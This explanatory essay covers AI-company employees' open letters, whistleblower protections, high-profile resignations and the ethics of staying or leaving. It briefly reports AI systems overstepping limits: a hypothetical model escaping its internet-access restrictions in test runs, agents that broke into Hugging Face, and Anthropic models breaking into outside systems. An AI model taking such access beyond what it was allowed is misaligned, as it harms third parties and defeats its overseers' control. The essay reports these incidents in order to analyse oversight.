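On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. Six people from OpenAI signed anonymously, four of them current employees. Of the five current employees who signed, only Nanda did so by name. The prominent AI researchers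 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that while governments do not effectively oversee AI companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and that confidentiality agreements prevent them from doing so. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
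2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

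The first principle would rule out the terms that Kokotajlo had refused. The word "verifiably" makes the second harder to meet, because callers to a hotline that a company runs itself have to trust that nobody will trace them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. These arrangements might not have done much to reassure an employee who objected to one of Altman's own decisions.

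The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would judge for themselves whether the other processes had failed. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. Suppose 1,000 employees know a secret, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 63%. If the secret is a weakness in a model's safeguards, criminals will learn of it too.

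The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. An independent expert who saw the evidence could then catch many false alarms before they became public. A company that dislikes the fourth principle therefore has a good reason to adopt the second.

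### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, on 28 July, insiders published a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and asked nothing of their employers. The request covers only AI that does AI research. The signatories reasoned that automating this research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field.

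They did not list the tools. An agreement to slow down would need at least a way to check that a rival had done so and an agreed measure of how much research AI was doing. The letter says the effort should build on existing work to monitor new models. This probably refers to a June executive order in which President Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

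The copy that akrolsmir made on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, and a slightly later version of the website has 1,171. Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day after the launch, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk' before Altman's White House* reported 1,293 later that week. About 88% of those 1,293 had therefore signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had probably collected most of the names privately, so the first people to sign didn't have to do so publicly on their own.

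Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 (about 24%) signed anonymously. Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter had done so anonymously. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference makes sense because the earlier letter criticised the signatories' employers, while many of the bosses signed the later one.

Those bosses included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann at Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen at OpenAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, and its co-founder Shane Legg did so within the week. Neel Nanda signed again. The list also includes a recruiter, a network engineer and several salespeople, so not every signatory works on frontier models.

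The first day's signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In a rough calculation quoted by Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask divided that evening's slightly higher counts by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is unreliable because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of Google. It's also impossible to tell from the percentages how many people disagreed and how many never saw the letter. Still, OpenAI's share is far below the more than 90% of its staff, then much smaller, who signed the threat to leave in 2023.

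### What the signatories disagreed about

Seventy people left comments on the first day, and they disagreed about many things, including how urgent the problem is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the models' advanced security skills, but still worried about AI agents attacking poorly protected hospitals.

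They also disagree about whether pacing would help. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from slowing down together, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world might never need. She signed because she thought nobody could safely invent it during a crisis.

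Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed to Chinese interest in cooperating on safety. Others worried about who would control AI. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how any government might use AI. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

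Some of them may mean different things by pacing. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to shift more effort into safety research without slowing research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international work on pacing partly because pacing still needed a definition.

Only a few comments criticize the writer's own employer. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Most of the others describe competition as an outside force acting on everyone. That is partly fair, but the writers' own companies also create the competition.

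### Why the letter does not ask for a slowdown

These disagreements largely explain the letter's wording. Hadfield and Moore, and probably Song, would not have signed a demand to slow down now. Mowshowitz points to several choices that let more people sign. The letter separates preparing for an intervention from carrying one out, uses the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had called for a pause or a shutdown, and doesn't spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. So a person could sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary yet, or that AI might kill everyone.

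Another reason to prepare first is that if nobody can check whether a competitor has slowed down, a government that wants a slowdown in a crisis will have to either trust its rivals or resort to crude measures. Building the tools for checking in advance is a small burden by comparison, and they would be useful even to somebody who hoped never to need them.

But wording that chief executives can sign comfortably doesn't oblige them to do much. No company had to delay a model, publish a threshold or spend more on safety because its leaders signed. By the working test of self-scrutiny, the letter identifies a real problem but commits nobody to changing what they do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have noticed this, since in his comment he asked the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

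The letter's main achievement may have been to create what Schulman calls common knowledge. A researcher who privately wants a slowdown may think she is nearly alone, and so may her counterpart at another company. After the letter, each knows that the other is worried and knows that the other knows it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination then becomes possible.

### How companies and the government responded

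OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that progress might one day become so fast that the world would have to pace it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. The day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. We therefore can't necessarily infer what a company will do from a senior scientist's signature.

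The Next Web lists three objections to the letter. Critics asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. They also suspected the largest companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". His objection applies much more to Amodei than to most of the signatories, because one engineer can't stop a training run. Several hundred acting together might be able to.

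The administration had argued that international rules would hobble the United States against China. It made its position clearer in September, in response to Amodei's essay rather than the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, told companies frightened by their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as The Tribune's *"If they can't do it, step aside"* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said much the same on television, according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Trump promised in a speech that he would "never stifle" AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also said of the AI hotline with China that he had not wanted to do anything because America was leading.

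None of this supplies the tools the signatories requested. It makes pressure inside the companies more important, because a government that tells companies to restrain themselves leaves the decision with their leaders. In the same month, Trump warned "leakers" to beware, which may discourage people with evidence from coming forward.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report rule-breaking. If no rule forbids the release of a dangerous model, an employee who warns about it may not be protected. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. One federal act protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

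California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees, or to silence them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects the same employees when they report breaches of SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist.

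SB 53's special protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers from AI, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, although Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as already covering them. In late September,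 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a House proposal that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, including California's frontier safety law. The broader draft it came from has its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on employees would depend on which parts became law.

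In Europe, a 2019 directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 it has also covered the EU's AI Act. The directive still protects only people who report breaches, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release may well be a breach. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. An American working in San Francisco could send it evidence, but she couldn't count on the directive to protect her job.

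Company policies fill part of the gap. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with a hotline and a promise not to retaliate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. In it, Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The company had used such clauses in some severance agreements, and had said in July that it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Google and Meta rely mostly on general codes of conduct. Company policies can cover cases too small for SB 53, but each company investigates complaints under its own policy and can rewrite it.

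### An engineer with ten days

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco trains coding agents for a large developer. Ten days before a release, she finds that the new model got around the limits on its internet access in 3 of 200 test runs. Her managers think the safeguards are good enough, and no law forbids the release.

She should first read the company's safety framework closely. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so if the release would break a promise in it, it would also break the law. California's general whistleblower law then protects her, whatever her job is, as long as she reports the violation internally or to a government agency.

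If the framework allows the release, her position is much worse. She trains agents and doesn't manage risk, so SB 53's clause on dangers may not cover her. She would also need reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face was far smaller than that, so an OpenAI employee who had predicted it might not have qualified.

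| Whom she tells | What she can say | What protects her |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the company's hotline | Everything, including the test results | Company policy, and SB 53 if she is in a covered job and the danger is catastrophic |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | What she found and why it worries her | SB 53 on the same two conditions, or general whistleblower law if she reports a violation |
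| The EU's AI Office | Evidence that the release breaches the AI Act | The EU directive, though it may be of little use against an American employer |
| An outside evaluator working for the company | Whatever the company has authorised | The company's permission |
| A journalist or the public | Her opinion and facts already in public, but not the test results | Any promise by the company to allow criticism over safety |

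The table is simplified, and she should see a lawyer before she takes any documents out of the building. American trade-secret law lets her share secrets in confidence with a lawyer or an official, but, like the other protections, it applies only when she is reporting a suspected violation of law.

All of these protections are also slow. The first monthly update on her report could arrive after the release, and a lawsuit over retaliation can take years. Her best chance in ten days is probably to repeat the test with a colleague, persuade the people who built the safeguards to sign a joint memo, and ask the responsible manager to write down which result would delay the release. The memo would make her harder to single out, and her manager would have to overrule several experts in writing. It gives her no legal protection, because American labour law protects employees who act together over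 their own pay and conditions but mostly doesn't cover complaints about danger to the public.

### What staff pressure has changed

Staff pressure has changed some decisions. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, which staff had no way to enforce once their campaign was over.

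OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms is another clear case, because it followed the disclosures within days. But it only partly supports the case for staying, since Kokotajlo had already left and OpenAI gave way under press coverage based on leaked documents. *A Right to Warn* came out almost two weeks later, so it didn't cause the withdrawal. The letter may have influenced legislation, because its signatories complained that the law covered only illegal activity, and SB 53 and Grassley's bill both address that gap. But legislators also knew about the exit agreements, so nobody can say how much the letter added.

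The best recent evidence for staying comes from OpenAI. The Korea Times reports that in late September 2026 the company said it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had raised safety concerns. If that account is accurate, employees held back a frontier model without resigning or leaking anything. But the account is the company's own, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution after its agents broke into another company that summer.

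Any effect of *Pacing the Frontier* is much harder to find. Amodei called for pacing six weeks later and Anthropic then delayed a training run, but he had signed the letter himself, so its signatories can't easily claim to have persuaded him. OpenAI's pause in August followed the Hugging Face attack. The signatories addressed their request only to the US government, which has not started the effort they asked for.

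Staff seem to do best when they ask for something their own company can grant, such as ending a contract or dropping a clause. In November 2023, staff told their company they would stop work unless it changed a particular decision, but so far no large group is known to have done this over safety. Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter, resigned six weeks later.

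## The case for leaving

Someone who stays at an AI company to improve it has to believe that staying achieves something, but someone who leaves doesn't need to believe that her resignation will. She may think that certain work is wrong for her to do, even if the company will hire another person to do it. Most people accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, few would call it pointless for a doctor to refuse to assist at an execution, even if a colleague is willing to do it.

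Other people leave because they expect it to do some good, for instance by warning the public or depriving the company of their skills. Later events can show that such a plan failed, but not that the doctor should have assisted.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. A friend tried to talk him out of joining because the work might be dangerous for the world, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He noticed when Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, but he assumed that governments would slow the technology down if necessary. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to CTV News. He resigned after four months.

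He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but for different reasons. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of his post. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic did understand this, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

He didn't think Anthropic's people were careless or insincere. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was cutting corners, but he feared that competition would make it do so later (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that a company under pressure to race has to skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that people's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to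 justify pushing ahead. Good intentions are little protection against this pressure and may even add to it, because a company that trusts itself more than its rivals has a stronger reason to beat them.

Coxon also objected to who was making the decision. He called accepting the race and entering its last stage a "hubristic gamble", and thought nobody should launch it from a private company's internal chat. This objection would apply however competent Anthropic was, even if it had a 99% chance of success, because most of the people exposed to the remaining 1% risk never agreed to it.

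Anthropic's staff must stay six months to keep any of their shares. Coxon left two months short of that and gave up all his equity. Its value is unknown, but most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company went public in November, according to Boursorama's *Dingue de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised more harshly. When a Stanford professor asked him about them on 9 November, he called them "blood money" and said that he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give everything he earns from the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

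He ended his post by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reads this as a call to follow his lead, but researchers could also call for different conditions without resigning. Before resigning, he had talked to many colleagues. He told *TIME*, in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that most agreed about the risk but had accepted the race as a fact and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

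### Evan Hubinger's reply

Hubinger was one of those who stayed. In the post where he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He rated the risk from current models as small, according to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*. This makes his choice easier to understand, since he expects the worst danger from future systems and his job is to prepare for them.

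Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks also wrote that senior staff tend to be more worried than junior staff. If he is right, the people with the most power to change course are also the most worried, and most of them have stayed.

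Some readers thought this reflected worse on Anthropic than the resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport says he found the replies more shocking than Coxon's post. In most industries, an engineer who put the chance of killing everyone at one in ten would have to stop work. Hubinger can defend staying only if he believes the risk would be at least as high without him, which is the participation argument applied to one employee.

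That is easier for Hubinger to believe than it would have been for Coxon, because Hubinger studies whether models are safe, while Coxon's work made them more capable. Both men could therefore have chosen correctly. But NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon said at Stanford he was not convinced he was having more effect outside than he would have had by staying and doing safety research, and that he did not rule out going back. Ten days later he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. If that is true, he would have been right to leave, but it is hard to reconcile with what he said at Stanford.

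### What earlier leavers objected to

People have resigned from AI companies over quite different ethical objections, though they are often treated as a single movement. One way to tell the objections apart is to ask what the company could have done to keep each person.

| Who left | Where and when | Reason given | What might have met the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | No confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful | Outside control of OpenAI, or different leaders |
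| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | More people and computing power for safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | Hard to say |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Dropping the advertisements |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | A race to build AI that improves itself | An agreement between companies, or limits set by governments |

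Hitzig, a research scientist, objected specifically to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that users had told the chatbot extraordinarily private things, and that the business OpenAI was building would give it an incentive to break its own rules about using them. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI, in response, says it will label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's replies. Outsiders can check over time whether it does both.

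Leike's complaint was broader, but it was about how one company set its priorities. He joined Anthropic the same month, so he didn't object to building frontier AI. Kokotajlo, who had lost faith in OpenAI altogether, now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI.

Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, is the hardest to classify. He wrote a two-page letter with footnotes about several connected crises, including AI, and said he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes a passage in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no decision that Anthropic should reverse, so it would have been hard for the company to answer him.

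Coxon comes closest to rejecting AI development altogether, though he thinks AI is useful and could do a great deal of good. He objects to companies racing to build systems that develop their own successors, and in November he said that Anthropic should refuse to do this.

The distinction matters when outsiders use resignations as evidence about a particular company. Hitzig's and Leike's departures count against OpenAI, but Coxon's does not show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, since he thinks it is better than the one competitor he knows. A careful company could lose many people for the same reason, because it hires people who worry about the danger.

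### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of refusing work that somebody else will do anyway. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will push the work along faster.

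A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their effects on everyone's welfare, will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive a little later. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he objected more strongly to the reasoning behind it. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what his rival would do in the laboratory as for what he does himself, so what George ought to do depends on other people's plans. His opposition to these weapons becomes just one preference to weigh with the rest, although he has built his life partly around it.

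Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. He meant that a person's actions should come from the convictions she takes most seriously, which is different from being honest or having a clean reputation. He argued that a theory leaves her without any real convictions if it requires her to drop them whenever someone else's behaviour changes the calculation.

Utilitarians can reply that George's misery matters but is small compared with the deaths that a faster rival might cause. They can also say that a man who keeps his conscience clear while others die is being self-indulgent. Integrity also seems a poor guide by itself, because a fanatic who acts on his deepest convictions has it too.

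Peter Railton offered a subtler reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He argued that someone can believe consequences determine what is right without calculating them before every action, and may do more good over a lifetime by having firm commitments and mostly keeping them. George's refusal to work on weapons could be one such commitment. If many chemists shared it, the laboratory might struggle to find someone keen to take the job in his place.

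Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In his second example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but denied that this was obvious. So even on Williams's view, an AI researcher who could substantially reduce the risk of extinction by staying would have a strong reason to stay. But Jim knows his shot would save nineteen people, whereas the researcher can only guess how much her staying would help, and her high salary gives her an incentive to guess favourably.

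### Causing harm and being complicit in it

George would never release the gas himself, only help the people who might. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) distinguish people who commit a wrong together, by sharing in planning it or carrying it out, from people who are complicit because they knowingly contribute to a wrong that others commit. A complicit person is usually less to blame, but how much less depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributed, how important her contribution was and whether she shared the wrongdoers' purpose.

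On one account, someone can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened without her, as long as her contribution was the sort that might have made the difference. So "they would only have hired someone else" is a weak excuse, just as it would be for a getaway driver who could have been replaced.

They also hold that complicity can be justified. One of their cases is the aid given to Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the genocide of 1994. The people who had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and used the aid to strengthen themselves, but the camps also held large numbers of refugees who needed food and medicine. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed for a time. All of them knew that helping the refugees meant helping the killers, but they disagreed about whether the good outweighed the harm.

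Under the theory, an AI company employee's responsibility depends on her job. A pretraining researcher helps make the dangerous technology, so if making it is wrong, she is close to being one of the wrongdoers. A safety researcher has a different purpose, but she also helps the company release its products and look responsible, which puts her in much the same position as the aid worker.

A charge of complicity assumes that there is a wrong to be complicit in. Genocide is clearly wrong, but Coxon and Amodei disagree about whether it is wrong to build frontier AI under competitive pressure, so the charge can't settle their disagreement. It does count against someone who thinks that her company is acting wrongly but that she bears no responsibility because others would replace her.

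### Whether leaving does any good

Replacement matters more to those who leave in the hope of slowing a company down. Suppose a researcher leaves, the company takes six months to fill her post, and the new person does 90% as much. Over two years, the company loses about a third of the work she would have done. The loss is real, but it's a third of one person's work in a company with several thousand employees, and it will shrink as AI models take over more of the research.

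Where people go after leaving matters a lot. Leike took his skills from one frontier developer to another. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, so he now uses his skills on behalf of outsiders. Probably the most consequential departure came in 2021, when several people who were worried about safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

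Another worry is that the cautious leave first, making the remaining staff less cautious as a group. Across a whole company, this would probably be slow. If 300 of 1,000 employees at a hypothetical company would object to a reckless release, 60 of them resign, and 15% of their replacements would also object, the company still has 249 objectors. The effect can be drastic in a small team. OpenAI dissolved Leike's safety team soon after he and Ilya Sutskever left.

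There are some signs of such sorting between companies. Coxon told *TIME* that OpenAI had many more people who were there only for the money or had not thought about the stakes. A much smaller share of OpenAI's staff than of Anthropic's signed the July letter. But Anthropic has always recruited worried people, so the difference may come as much from who joined Anthropic as from who left OpenAI.

Departures can also embolden the people who remain. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly in direct response to Coxon. But Coxon's own history suggests an exit may take a long time to influence anyone. He noticed Kokotajlo's departure in 2024, kept training models for two more years, and now names the AI Futures Project as an inspiration.

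The journalist Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that the researcher offered no documents, named no project to stop and proposed no law, so his warning was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who predicted that such vagueness would produce terrible policy.

Forlini is mostly right about the evidence but less right about the proposals. Coxon's post mentioned agreements between American companies and, if necessary, a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He told *TIME* that the leading companies should at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. These are proposals, though they leave out how to define a capability and who would enforce a ban.

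He also rejects the label "whistleblower", because he says he only repeated in public what researchers say to each other. That limits what outsiders can learn from his words, but they can learn something from what he gave up. Anyone can sign a letter, but a researcher who privately thought the danger was exaggerated would probably have waited two months for his shares. A former colleague also described him as a normal researcher who was not especially vocal about safety, which makes his resignation more surprising, and so more informative, than a known campaigner's would be.

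Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk openly about the risks of AI. Resigning also freed Coxon to give his opinions, but he still observes a confidentiality agreement. On 13 November he said that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his leaving, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). The chart covers the period up to October 2026, so he had presumably seen an earlier version before he left.

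The chart shows how much Anthropic's improved methods have reduced the computing power needed for pretraining. A multiplier of 4 means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Coxon thought the curve showed that progress was accelerating, and was amazed that Anthropic had published it. But the vertical axis has no numbers, and the points are approximate and illustrative, according to a footnote. Omar Khattab of MIT said this left the chart without any content. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was ordinary legal language. Coxon could probably have settled the matter, but he said that although he wished he could discuss the absolute figures, he would not break his agreement.

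### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, also lists Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives.

Coxon said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He also said that the companies moved fast, broke things and fixed them later. This is harsher than his comments on Anthropic in September, when he said he had seen no corners cut. He may have changed his mind after Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into outside systems, or he may have been describing the industry as a whole.

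The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's point about the numbers was reasonable, but her answer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to keep building.

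CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the council was considering ten bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The money could make up for equity they lose by speaking out. The bill would not have paid Coxon, because he didn't accuse his employers of breaking a law.

### What followed Coxon's exit

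Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days. Leike's comparable post in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Sharma's got about 1 million in its first two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Soon afterward, Amodei called for pacing and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

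Much of this was under way before the resignation, so the resignation alone probably did not move the industry. OpenAI's August pause and Pachocki's essay came earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face had already given the public a concrete example of what could go wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders had also been working on a bill to pause AI development.

Lichtenberg also says that public anger about data centres, which a majority had come to oppose earlier in the year, made people readier to believe bad news about AI. He adds that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't show that he had better evidence than Sharma or Hinton.

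Critics have called the resignation part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that favours the largest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of them quickly shared his statements, so part of the statements' reach can be explained without a coordinated plan.

Coxon can fairly be credited with prompting Hubinger's and Marks's statements, since both were answering his post, and with his own testimony. His effect on the companies' decisions is much less clear. At Stanford he said that they talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff, but no exodus has followed. Amodei did not link Anthropic's delayed training run to any incident. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Coxon spent the first day of trading outside its headquarters, speaking to protesters.

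## The case against trusting developers' self-criticism

Coxon, Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter disagree about what an insider should do, but they all want the public to believe insiders' warnings. Two groups of critics distrust those warnings. One thinks AI needs firm control but doesn't want the people who profit from AI to decide what that control should be. The other thinks the warnings exaggerate the danger or serve the companies, and worries that governments will act on them.

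### Karpf on who should set the pace

Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei's worry comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to make every company do the testing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

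Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Invited evaluators have no such backing. Pay is also a problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works beside its staff on the same data for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. If people with a stake in Anthropic match those salaries, the evaluators are hardly independent.

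Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed.

Government backing may not be enough either. Supervisors had 31 open warnings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Their failure is still a poor reason to rely on evaluators with even less power.

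Karpf also wants regulators to use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. By October the commission had demanded information about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

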